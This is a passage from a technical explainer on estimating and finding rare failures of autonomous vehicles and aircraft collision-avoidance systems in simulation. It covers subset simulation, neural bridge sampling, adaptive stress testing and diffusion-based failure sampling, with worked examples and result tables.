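However, neighbouring runs in a chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent runs. Engineers account for this with a factor $\gamma$, multiplying the variance of a stage by $1+\gamma$. The first stage has no chains, so its $\gamma$ is zero. If $\gamma$ were 3 in the other five, the overall error would rise from 23 to 43 per cent. If the chains failed to move at all, the second stage would contain only 100 different runs, the third 10, and the fourth 1,000 copies of a single run.

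The errors of the stages are also correlated, because each stage begins with survivors from the one before. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) derives an error formula that includes this correlation. In the six-stage example, if the errors of all the stages were perfectly correlated, the formula would give an error of 57 per cent instead of 23, even with perfect chains.

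Breitung also repeated a textbook problem 500 times and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, but their logarithms roughly followed a bell curve. A tester should therefore calculate the confidence interval on a logarithmic scale. For an estimate of $10^{-6}$ with an error of 43 per cent, the usual 95 per cent interval is $0.15 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.85 \times 10^{-6}$, while the logarithmic one is about $0.44 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$. Both bounds of the usual interval are lower, so it makes the system look safer than the logarithmic one does.

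### A score that leads to the wrong crash

Subset simulation works well if the danger score gets steadily worse on the way to every important kind of failure. The smallest distance to another vehicle often fails this condition. A car in a narrow street may safely pass half a metre from parked vehicles, while a motorway crash can begin with a gap of 40 metres. If distance were the score, the early stages would fill up with harmless drives through narrow streets. Time to collision would be a better score, because a car driving past a parked vehicle is not on course to hit it.

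Breitung constructed a case with two variables, $u_1$ and $u_2$, that each follow a standard bell curve. The system fails if $u_1$ exceeds 4, which has a probability of $3.17\times10^{-5}$, or if $u_2$ exceeds 5, which has a probability of $2.87\times10^{-7}$. Near the centre, the score worsens faster as $u_2$ grows than as $u_1$ grows. Further out, the reverse is true, but by then most of the surviving runs have a high $u_2$. If no run with a high $u_1$ survives, the estimate will be about 110 times too low.

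The tester could have used the smaller of $4-u_1$ and $5-u_2$ as the score. This score defines the same failures, but it would have led the runs to the more likely one. The true failure probability doesn't depend on the score, so repeating a test with a different score is a useful check. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of them is wrong.

The method can also lose failure modes when the score treats them all equally. Another of Breitung's examples has four equally probable failure regions. In 50 repetitions with 500 runs per stage, subset simulation found all four regions only 9 times. It found three regions 29 times, two regions 11 times and one region once. Breitung argues that users cannot tell from subset simulation's output alone when it has missed a region, and he recommends the method only where another method can confirm the result.

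### A crash without a near miss

Crashes caused by an undetected object are harder to reach in stages, because there may be no near misses to use as intermediate steps. Suppose the failure probability of $10^{-6}$ is split equally between tight cut-ins and crashes into a trailer parked across the lane. If the perception system detects the trailer, the car stops 15 metres away; otherwise, it hits the trailer without braking.

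The first threshold of 8 metres removes every run in which the car stopped for the trailer. The remaining runs are nearly all tight cut-ins, and no small change turns one of these into a run with an undetected trailer. The later stages therefore find only cut-in crashes, and the estimate settles near $5\times10^{-7}$, half the true value.

In about one test in 2,000, the first 1,000 runs include a trailer crash. That run is kept at every selection. If the runs generated from it also crash, there are 10 trailer crashes in the second stage and 100 in the third, where the test stops with an estimate of $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. This estimate is 1,000 times too high, so the errors are as lopsided as with the missed lorry in importance sampling.

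A better score would include how long an object in the car's path goes undetected. The stages could then move from lapses of a tenth of a second to half a second and on to a crash. This requires access to the perception system's output, or a model of its errors. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses an error model with importance sampling, drawing the errors from a proposal distribution that depends on the current situation. In simulated automatic braking, a high percentage of the runs failed, and the failures were also fairly probable. But if the perception system never recognises a certain kind of trailer, there are no short lapses for the stages to start from, and the tester has to think of varying the trailer's appearance.

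### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard thresholds with a penalty that grows from stage to stage. Let $d(x)$ be the distance by which a run misses failure, with $d(x)=0$ for a crash. Stage $k$ samples scenarios in proportion to

$$\rho_k(x) = p(x)\,e^{-\beta_k d(x)}$$

where $\beta_0$ is zero, so the first stage is ordinary traffic. At $\beta = 0.1$ per metre, a run that misses by 10 metres keeps 37 per cent of its natural density, and at $\beta = 1$ it keeps about 0.005 per cent. A crash always keeps all of it. As $\beta$ increases, the runs come closer and closer to the failure distribution.

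A smooth penalty also has a slope, which shows how to change a scenario to make it more dangerous. The method uses this slope to guide its Markov chains. If the simulator can't calculate the slope, the tester has to estimate it with a surrogate model.

Without thresholds, there are no survivors to count, so each stage needs another way to work out its factor. Let $Z_k$ be the total of $\rho_k$ over all scenarios. The ratio $Z_k/Z_{k-1}$ then takes the place of the 0.1 in the earlier example. The tester could estimate it by averaging $\rho_k/\rho_{k-1}$ over the runs from stage $k-1$, but a few runs close to failure might dominate the average. *Bridge sampling* uses the runs from both stages and compares each stage with a density halfway between them, $\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}\rho_k}$:

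$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\left[\sqrt{\rho_k/\rho_{k-1}}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{k}\left[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}/\rho_k}\right]}$$

Suppose half the runs in one stage miss by 2 metres and half by 10, and $\beta$ increases by 0.5. The top average is 0.344. In the next stage, 98 per cent of runs miss by 2 metres, so the bottom average is 1.84. Their ratio is 0.187, the same as the exact value, $(e^{-1}+e^{-5})/2$. With few runs, the square roots help by making extreme ratios less extreme.

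The estimate is accurate only if neighbouring stages overlap. The method's neural network learns to stretch and shift the runs from each stage until they resemble a standard bell curve, which increases the overlap without changing the ratio.

Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls and repeated each test ten times. The table shows their mean-square errors converted to typical percentage errors.

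| Problem (number of variables) | Failure probability | Crude Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Bridge sampling, no network | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial formula (2) | $3.6\times10^{-6}$ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Mountain car (2) | $1.6\times10^{-5}$ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 (100) | $2.3\times10^{-5}$ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 (100) | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
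| Racing game, driver 1 (24) | about $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing game, driver 2 (24) | about $9.5\times10^{-6}$ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

In the mountain-car problem, a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Earlier researchers had formally proved that a neural-network controller always succeeds when the car starts at rest within a certain range of positions. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof didn't cover, and it failed about 16 times in a million. The failure region was so irregular that the Markov chains moved through it poorly, and multilevel splitting did worse than crude Monte Carlo.

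The two racing programs had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the first was more than twice as likely to have a disastrous race. The evidence on accuracy is weaker here because the reference probabilities come from 2 million crude runs, which would contain only about 50 failures for the first program and 19 for the second. The researchers therefore left any bias out of these error figures. A failure in the game was only a low score on a randomly generated track, and none of the six problems involved other traffic.

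### From benchmarks to road scenarios

In 2019, researchers had already tried adaptive importance sampling on a more realistic target, a commercially available driver-assistance system that they tested in simulation as a black box. They used the method to find and rank the system's failures and to estimate the probability of an accident in standard traffic.

*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method published by Ji and colleagues in 2025 that applies subset simulation to driving. The method learns a distribution of scenarios from recordings of cars following one another, gives each simulated run a risk score, and uses adaptive Markov chains. Song and colleagues presented it and 16 other methods to 21 practitioners at a large car maker. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that the large number of variables in a scenario was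 a key limitation. These responses come from one company, and the review doesn't report how accurate the method's estimates were.

The chain is less efficient when scenarios have many variables. Suppose a random change to one variable makes the scenario 10 per cent less common in traffic. If the program changes 100 variables this way at once, the new scenario is only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003 per cent, as common as the old one, and the program almost always rejects it. It can change fewer variables or make smaller changes, but then the chain moves slowly and $\gamma$ grows.

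The shape of the failure region can cause difficulty as well as the number of variables. Multilevel splitting handled the rocket's 100 wind variables well but failed on the mountain car's two. The accuracy of crude Monte Carlo depends on neither the number of variables nor the shape of the failure region, as Beck and Zuev (2015) point out in *Rare Event Simulation*. Driving software could present both difficulties, because a busy junction has many variables and the inconsistent behaviour that Li and colleagues found would make the failure region irregular.

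Helal and Elvira keep the stages but replace the Markov chains with their adaptive set of proposals. The final estimate reuses the runs from all the stages. Dropping the chains avoids their slow movement but brings back the weights, which cause trouble when there are many variables. They report better accuracy with fewer runs than competing methods on standard engineering benchmarks, which don't include a driving system.

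## Adaptive stress testing and the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, which is the failing run with the highest probability under the natural distribution. It returns a single run that an engineer can replay and study. Unlike subset simulation, it does not estimate the overall probability of failure.

The method treats the search as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, a program chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The actions are the disturbances, including errors in sensor readings, and the system under test reacts as it normally would. Because the program controls everything random, the starting conditions and the disturbances determine the run. The program uses reinforcement learning to repeat the run many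 times and adjust the disturbances to increase the total reward.

### The reward, term by term

In the general form that Koren and colleagues give, with log-probability as the reward for each action, the reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{while the run continues} \\ 0 & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if the run ends safely} \end{cases}$$

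Here $x_t$ is the disturbance, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation and $d$ is a distance between the car and whatever it might have hit.

The first line penalises unlikely disturbances, because the logarithm of a probability is zero for an event that is certain and becomes more negative as the event becomes rarer. A run that ends in failure receives no further penalty. A run that ends safely receives a large fixed penalty, $\alpha$, plus $\beta$ for every metre of distance. The distance term lets the program improve before it has caused a crash, because a miss by 1 metre scores better than a miss by 10.

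Lee and colleagues give a bonus for a failure and measure $d$ at the closest approach during the run, while the crosswalk tests described below measure it at the end.

### A three-step path

Suppose a pedestrian crosses in three steps. At each step, they keep a steady pace with probability 0.69, walk faster with probability 0.30 or break into a run with probability 0.01. Only two sequences lead to a crash. The table uses $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$ per metre.

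| Pedestrian's steps | Outcome | Probability | Sum of logs | Final penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, faster, faster | Crash | 0.027 | −3.61 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Steady, steady, run | Crash | 0.0048 | −5.35 | 0 | −5.35 |
| Steady, steady, steady | Safe by 2 metres | 0.33 | −1.11 | −12 | −13.11 |

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A larger probability has a larger logarithm, so the failing path with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. Adding the raw probabilities would select the wrong crash, because they sum to 1.39 for the second path and 0.90 for the first.

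The example also shows why $\alpha$ has to be large. Without it, the safe run would score −3.11, higher than either crash, so the program would learn to let the pedestrian cross. If the most likely crash were a billion times less likely than an uneventful run, $\alpha$ and the distance penalty together would have to exceed 21.

### Aircraft on a collision course

Lee and colleagues developed the method to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their altitude. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system called TCAS. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds. Until then, they flew according to a statistical model built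 from radar records, and the search controlled these manoeuvres.

The researchers received the prototype as a compiled program and could not see its internal state. They therefore controlled the simulator through *seeds*, numbers that fix the output of a random number generator. The same seeds in the same order always recreate the same run. The search, a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, builds a tree of seed sequences:

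1. Start from the fixed initial positions. At each point already in the tree, either try a new seed or return to an old one. The program limits new seeds so that it tries the old ones often enough to judge them, and after 100 visits to a point it has about 25 seeds there.
2. To choose among the seeds, take the one with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\ln N / n}$. $Q$ is the seed's average reward so far, $N$ the number of visits to this point, $n$ the number of times the program has tried this seed, and $c$ a constant. The second part favours seeds with few trials.
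3. On reaching a point outside the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds, which draw disturbances from the natural distribution.
4. Update the averages along the path with the total reward, and save the best run found so far.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near collision in 18 of them. They also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Crude Monte Carlo with the same computing time found none in two-aircraft encounters.

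In one failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X issued an instruction but before the pilots responded. One pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. In several three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X gave all three pilots the same climb rate, because it coordinates aircraft in pairs and the messages conflicted. The development team already knew about this problem, which is good evidence for the method because the search found a real design flaw without any information about where to look.

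### Testing two systems against each other

*Differential testing* looks for a failure that occurs in one system but not in another. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS. The reward was highest when ACAS X failed, TCAS stayed far from failure, and both runs were likely. The two simulated encounters stayed identical until the systems gave different advice.

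The researchers searched 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. They found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, from 10 starting positions. When they searched instead for near collisions that occurred only with TCAS, they found 39, from 22 starting positions. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because the system deliberately warns pilots later than TCAS does to avoid unnecessary alerts, which leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

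Ordinary simulations are much better evidence of relative safety than the path counts, which depend on how well the search worked and can include up to ten paths from the same start. In about 6 million simulated encounters, the near-collision probability was $2.18 \times 10^{-4}$ with TCAS and $1.74 \times 10^{-4}$ with ACAS X. Lee and colleagues find the higher path count for TCAS reassuring because it agrees with this result.

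The same approach could compare two versions of driving software and find a specific crash that an update introduced, long before road data could show a change in the crash rate.

### A car at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to driving with a deliberately simple test. A car with a desired speed of 25 miles per hour approaches a crosswalk on a two-lane neighbourhood road. The system under test is the Intelligent Driver Model, modified to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead. It ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road.

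At each step, the search sets six numbers for each pedestrian: two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. The natural distribution of each number is a bell curve centred on zero, so on average pedestrians keep a constant velocity and the sensors are accurate.

The researchers compared tree search with *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. In the table, a reward closer to zero means a more likely crash by the paper's measure.

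| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep learning found the better path every time. Tree search picks a single seed for each step, which determines the pedestrians' movements and all the sensor errors together, so it cannot keep a useful movement and remove the unnecessary noise that comes with it. A neural network can adjust each number separately. Setting the noise to zero afterwards would improve tree search's first score from −131 to −71.

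The difference in speed is less clear. The paper reports that deep learning needed less than 1 per cent of the steps that tree search needed, but in the second scenario it needed 43 per cent. The tree-search figures are also the average for one search multiplied by 100, to represent the repetitions needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search in the second scenario took an average of about 18,500 steps to find a collision, compared with 800,000 for deep learning.

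That scenario also produced the most useful crash. The pedestrian walked into the road at an almost constant pace, and the car reacted too late because it was not monitoring the area beyond the kerb. An engineer who sees the run can easily tell what to fix. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian.

The reward in these tests was $-\log(1+M)$ instead of the true log-probability. Here $M$ is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance is from the average. This reward can rank a less likely crash above a more likely one. One disturbance of four standard deviations lowers the reward by $\log 5$, or 1.6, while four disturbances of one standard deviation lower it by $4\log 2$, or 2.8. Under a bell curve, the four small disturbances are about 400 times as likely as the large one. The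 crashes in the table may therefore not be the most likely ones, even under the paper's own model of pedestrians. Later papers from the group use $-M$, which gives the two cases equal rewards.

The Mahalanobis distance does avoid one problem with densities, which is that their values depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a position error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The density of a zero error is about 4 per metre, or 0.04 per centimetre. Each extra step without an error therefore multiplies the density of the whole path by 4 in metres, but divides it by 25 in centimetres. A late crash could score higher than an early one in metres and lower in centimetres. With the Mahalanobis distance, a step without a disturbance adds no penalty in either unit.

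### One network for many starting positions

The first neural network needed the simulator's internal state as an input, which many commercial simulators do not provide. It also learned to cause a crash from only one starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, replaced it with a *recurrent* network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its inputs are the starting conditions and the previous disturbance. These are enough if the system under test adds no randomness, because the starting conditions and past disturbances then determine everything that has happened.

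The new test varied five starting values: the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the two coordinates of the pedestrian's position. Splitting each range in half gives 32 regions, and splitting each into thirds gives 243, so training a separate network for each region quickly becomes impractical. The researchers trained the older solvers at the centre of each of the 32 regions and the new network on the whole range at once.

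Tree search found a crash from 21 of the 32 centres, the original type of network found one from 29, and a recurrent network trained separately for each centre found one from 30. The general network found crashes from only 25, but its best crash scored −99, compared with −126 for the best crash from any other solver. When the general network could also choose starting points away from the centres, it found a crash in all 32 combinations.

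Another solver found crashes from all but two of the centres, so at least five of the seven where the general network found no crash do have one. A search that finds no failure is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

Even an efficient search takes tens of thousands of simulator steps, which is too slow if each step has to generate camera images and run the full driving software. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first find a crash in a cheap simulator and then adapt it to a detailed one with the *backward algorithm*:

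1. Replay the cheap crash in the detailed simulator, which may no longer produce a collision.
2. Start the detailed simulator 10 steps before the end of that path and train a network to cause a crash from there.
3. When it succeeds, move the starting point back 4 steps and train again. The network already knows how to finish the run, so it has only a little more to learn.
4. Continue until the run begins at the original start. If training fails at five starting points in a row, reject the crash as a product of the cheap simulator's inaccuracy.

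The network can depart from the original path, so it may still find a similar crash when that path produces only a near miss in the detailed simulator. The tests used the crosswalk again, with four differences between the simulators.

| What the cheap simulator lacked | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Detailed steps, ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short time steps (0.5 seconds instead of 0.1) | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
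| Precision (values rounded to one decimal place) | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| A filter to smooth sensor readings | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Perception from a simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The method used between 4.7 and 44 per cent as many steps in the detailed simulator as an ordinary search. In the third case, it saved 26,200 detailed steps but added 112,000 simpler ones, so it reduces total computation only if a detailed step takes at least 4.3 times as much computation as a simpler one. The paper reports one result for each method and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated searches.

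Reusing the network from the simpler simulator further reduced the number of steps needed in the detailed simulator, to 2,750 in the third case, but it sometimes found no crash. Koren and colleagues recommend trying this first and starting again with a new network if it fails.

They also tried the method in DriveSim, Nvidia's commercial simulator. After 265,450 steps in a simpler simulator, it found a crash in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, running the first 265,450 steps in DriveSim would have taken 27 days. The system under test was still the modified Intelligent Driver Model, not a commercial driving system.

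### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The most likely crash may not teach an engineer anything. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) identifies two common problems and changes the reward to address each. The search finds collisions that the car could not have avoided, and it keeps finding the same kind of collision.

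The first change uses *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a published set of rules that defines safe distances and the proper response when a vehicle gets too close. A collision counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. The researchers trained one network with each reward and drew 1,000 runs from each network. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every recorded collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who stepped out in front of it.

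The second change adds a bonus when the paths of the car and pedestrians differ from those in earlier failures. The test had two cars and two pedestrians, and coming within half a metre counted as a failure. Each search returned 25 failures.

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Leading car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
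| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The change revealed two new kinds of failure, although 15 of the 25 results were still not very useful. An unusual crash can now score higher than a more likely one, which weakens the search's original aim of finding the most likely failure. The bonus depends only on where the road users moved, so crashes with different paths may still have the same cause. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and left combining them to future work.

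A rule for assigning blame needs its own assumptions about braking limits and reaction time. With the braking limits in this study and no reaction time, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs a gap of 20 metres behind a car travelling at 25 metres per second, which is exactly the gap in the cut-in used as a running example. A reaction time of half a second raises the required gap to about 37 metres.

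*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, rewarding a collision only if the other car kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. *Dynasto* then replays the other car's actions from different starting positions to find more failures. The method found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone in a two-dimensional highway simulator.

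With the settings in *Dynasto*, the required gap in the running example is 38.5 metres. *Dynasto* would therefore discard a crash after the 20-metre cut-in, even though gentle braking would prevent it if the other car held its speed. The rule removes impossible situations, but it also removes some that a competent driver would handle. Neither the rule nor the reward accounts for how likely the other car's actions are.

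### Dependence on the disturbance model

Adaptive stress testing can rank failures only as accurately as it models the disturbances. In the three-step example, the most likely crash was the one where the pedestrian walked faster three times. If pedestrians in fact start running 10 per cent of the time and keep a steady pace 60 per cent of the time, the other crash has a probability of 0.036 and becomes the most likely.

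Assumptions about how errors persist over time can matter even more. The crosswalk model draws sensor errors independently at each step. Suppose a car loses track of a pedestrian in 1 per cent of steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of losing track for five in a row is $10^{-10}$. But real lapses tend to last, and if each has a 90 per cent chance of continuing to the next step, the probability is $0.01 \times 0.9^4$, or about 0.0066, which is 66 million times higher. A search that assumes independence would therefore be biased against long lapses, which are one of the most plausible causes of a crash.

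Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) argue in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* that adaptive stress testing needs a probability for every road user's actions, which may be infeasible to specify when drivers choose between distinct manoeuvres and react to one another. In their highway test, the search chose one of five manoeuvres for each of the eight nearest cars, which gives 390,625 combinations at every step.

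One study replaced the probabilities in the reward with a neural network trained on situations that people had labelled as dangerous or safe. When the network was uncertain, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead. Compared with a reward based on distance alone, this raised the median share of unsafe moments in a failing run from 21 to 32 per cent in one of two traffic set-ups. However, the method now finds a failure with many moments that people consider dangerous, rather than the most likely failure, and such a failure may be common or extremely rare on the road.

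### Why the result is not a failure probability

A trained search can make nearly every run fail, and people may mistake that share for a failure probability. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) made a commercial lorry-driving system collide in 94.6 per cent of simulated runs, although crude Monte Carlo produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. The high share reflects how well the program learned to cause collisions. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in 18 per cent of their two-aircraft encounters, about 1,000 times the probability that ordinary simulation gave for a later prototype.

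The probability of the path that the search returns leaves out every other way to fail, so it is not the failure probability either. It is a lower bound on the failure probability when the disturbances are discrete, as in the three-step example, but when they are continuous, the search returns a probability density, which gives no bound. One ACAS X path had a density of $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$, higher than the total near-collision probability of $1.74 \times 10^{-4}$ for the same version. This can happen because a density is not a probability and because the calculation takes the aircraft's starting positions as given. Other paths for that version had densities as low as $1.7 \times 10^{-19}$.

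A tester could try to estimate the failure probability by importance sampling, using the trained network as the proposal and weighting each new run by its likelihood ratio. But the network is trained to concentrate on the single best path, so the estimate would usually be too low, as it was when the proposal almost never generated the stopped lorry. The weight for a crosswalk run with 50 steps and six disturbances per step would also be a product of 300 ratios.

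Koren and colleagues say in their work on the backward algorithm that adaptive stress testing does not aim to estimate the total probability of failure. They warn that starting from crashes found in a less detailed simulator could lead to a serious underestimate of that probability, because some failures occur only in the more detailed one. For example, a simulator without a perception system cannot produce a crash in which the car fails to recognise a parked trailer.

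## Sampling the full range of failures

Adaptive stress testing returns one way for a system to fail. The *failure distribution* covers all the ways it can fail, weighted by how likely each is in ordinary driving. It is the natural distribution with the safe runs removed and the remaining probabilities divided by $\mu$ so that they add up to 1. The same distribution is the ideal proposal $q^*(x)$ for estimating $\mu$ by importance sampling, but here the tester wants the failures themselves.

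In the three-step pedestrian example, two sequences led to a crash, with probabilities of 0.027 and 0.0048. These add up to 0.0318, so the failure distribution assigns a probability of about 85 per cent to the first sequence and 15 per cent to the second. An engineer who fixes the cause of the first crash knows that about 15 per cent of the risk remains, which they could not learn from the most likely failure alone.

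A large sample from the failure distribution shows which kinds of failure exist and what share of failures each accounts for. It also gives an engineer enough examples of each common kind to look for a shared cause. But it doesn't show how often the system fails, because dividing by the failure probability $\mu$ removes that information. A system that fails once in a thousand runs can have the same failure distribution as one that fails once in a billion.

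*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) starts from the idea that sampling would be easy if the tester knew the chance of a crash from every state. The pedestrian first walks faster with probability 0.30, and the chance of a crash is then 0.09. Since the overall chance of a crash is 0.0318, the program would choose that step with probability $0.30\times0.09/0.0318$, or 85 per cent. Nobody knows these chances for a complete driving system, so practical methods must approximate the distribution.

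### Variety without reliable proportions

In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) returned to the car at the crosswalk, using a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that uses the slope of the simulation to move towards crashes. Of 20,000 draws, 78 per cent ended in a collision, compared with 0.05 per cent under crude Monte Carlo. In some collisions, sensor errors misled the car about a pedestrian who was walking normally. In others, the pedestrian changed direction and, in extreme cases, walked into a car that had already stopped.

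All ten crashes found by crude Monte Carlo came from sensor errors. Crude Monte Carlo samples each kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs, so the other kinds are probably a minority. The new method may not measure the size of that minority accurately, because it used 20 separate chains and a chain can stay near the kind of failure where it started. The share of each kind in the sample then partly depends on the starting points. The method also needs a simulator that can compute gradients, which rules out most commercial simulators.

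### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that learns to turn random static into realistic data, and developers use the same technique to generate images. During training, a program takes a real example $x_0$ and adds a little static, $z_k$, at each of $K$ steps:

$$x_k=\sqrt{1-\beta_k}\,x_{k-1}+\sqrt{\beta_k}\,z_k$$

The constants $\beta_k$ set how much noise each step adds. After the last step, nothing recognisable remains. The network learns to undo each step, so it can start from pure noise and produce a new example.

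Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trained such a network to generate disturbances, for example the errors in a car's sensor readings at every moment of a run. The network also receives a target for the run's *robustness*, a measure of how far the run stays from failure, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. The method doesn't need any recorded failures:

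1. Draw disturbance sequences from the natural distribution, simulate them and record the robustness of each run. Train the network on all of them.
2. Set a threshold that separates the least safe share of the runs, usually 30 or 50 per cent, from the rest.
3. Ask the network for new sequences, with targets spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
4. Simulate these sequences and record the robustness they actually produce, which may differ from the target.
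5. Add them to the data and retrain the network on every run, old or new, that is no safer than the threshold.
6. Lower the threshold to match the least safe share of the new runs, and repeat from step 3 until it reaches failure.

The stages resemble those of subset simulation, but the method uses neither likelihood ratios nor the acceptance test that keeps subset simulation's runs in their natural proportions. It wouldn't need a correction if the network reproduced those proportions perfectly at every level of robustness. But if the network generates one kind of near miss too often, the next network trains on that surplus, so the tester has to check the final proportions.

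Delecki and colleagues compared their samples with 1,000 true failures found by very long crude tests. They drew a neighbourhood around each true failure, extending to its fifth-nearest true failure. *Coverage* is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure. *Density* is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated failure falls into, scaled so that a perfect sampler scores about 1. The table shows their two hardest problems, a simulated lunar lander and the system that keeps an F-16 fighter from flying into the ground.

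| Problem (variables, failure probability) | Method | Runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander (400, $5.6\times10^{-7}$) | Diffusion sampling | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16 (1,200, $1.1\times10^{-4}$) | Diffusion sampling | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| | Cross-entropy, two bell curves | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |

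Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail most often but reached only 3 per cent of the neighbourhoods, as we would expect from a search for a single path. The diffusion network used 100,000 simulations. Crude Monte Carlo would probably have found no lander failures in that many, and the reference test took 2 billion runs and 520 days of processor time.

A sampler can score high on density and coverage and still generate failures in the wrong proportions. Suppose a system has two equally common kinds of failure, and a sampler generates one four times as often as the other but is otherwise perfect. The sampler's density would still be about 1, and its coverage would be about 0.90, compared with 0.97 for a perfect sampler.

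### Four directions at an intersection

The 2024 method trains a network for one fixed starting position. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) added the starting positions and speeds as inputs so that one network could handle many starts. Their simulated car follows the Intelligent Driver Model through an intersection while another car approaches from one of four directions. They trained a separate network for each direction and compared the results with up to 707 million crude runs.

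| Other car comes from | True failure probability | Generated runs that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South (the car's own road) | $1.45\times10^{-6}$ | 21% | 0.80 |
| West | $2.17\times10^{-5}$ | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | $9.25\times10^{-5}$ | 1.6% | 0.78 |
| North | $7.57\times10^{-4}$ | 0.48% | 0.90 |

The direction with the lowest true failure probability has the highest share of failures among the generated runs, and the direction with the highest probability has the lowest share. A reader who took the third column as a measure of risk would therefore rank the safest direction as the most dangerous. The network's advantage over crude Monte Carlo also varies by direction. It produced failures about 150,000 times as often for cars from the south, but only about 6 times as often for cars from the north, after 90 hours of training.

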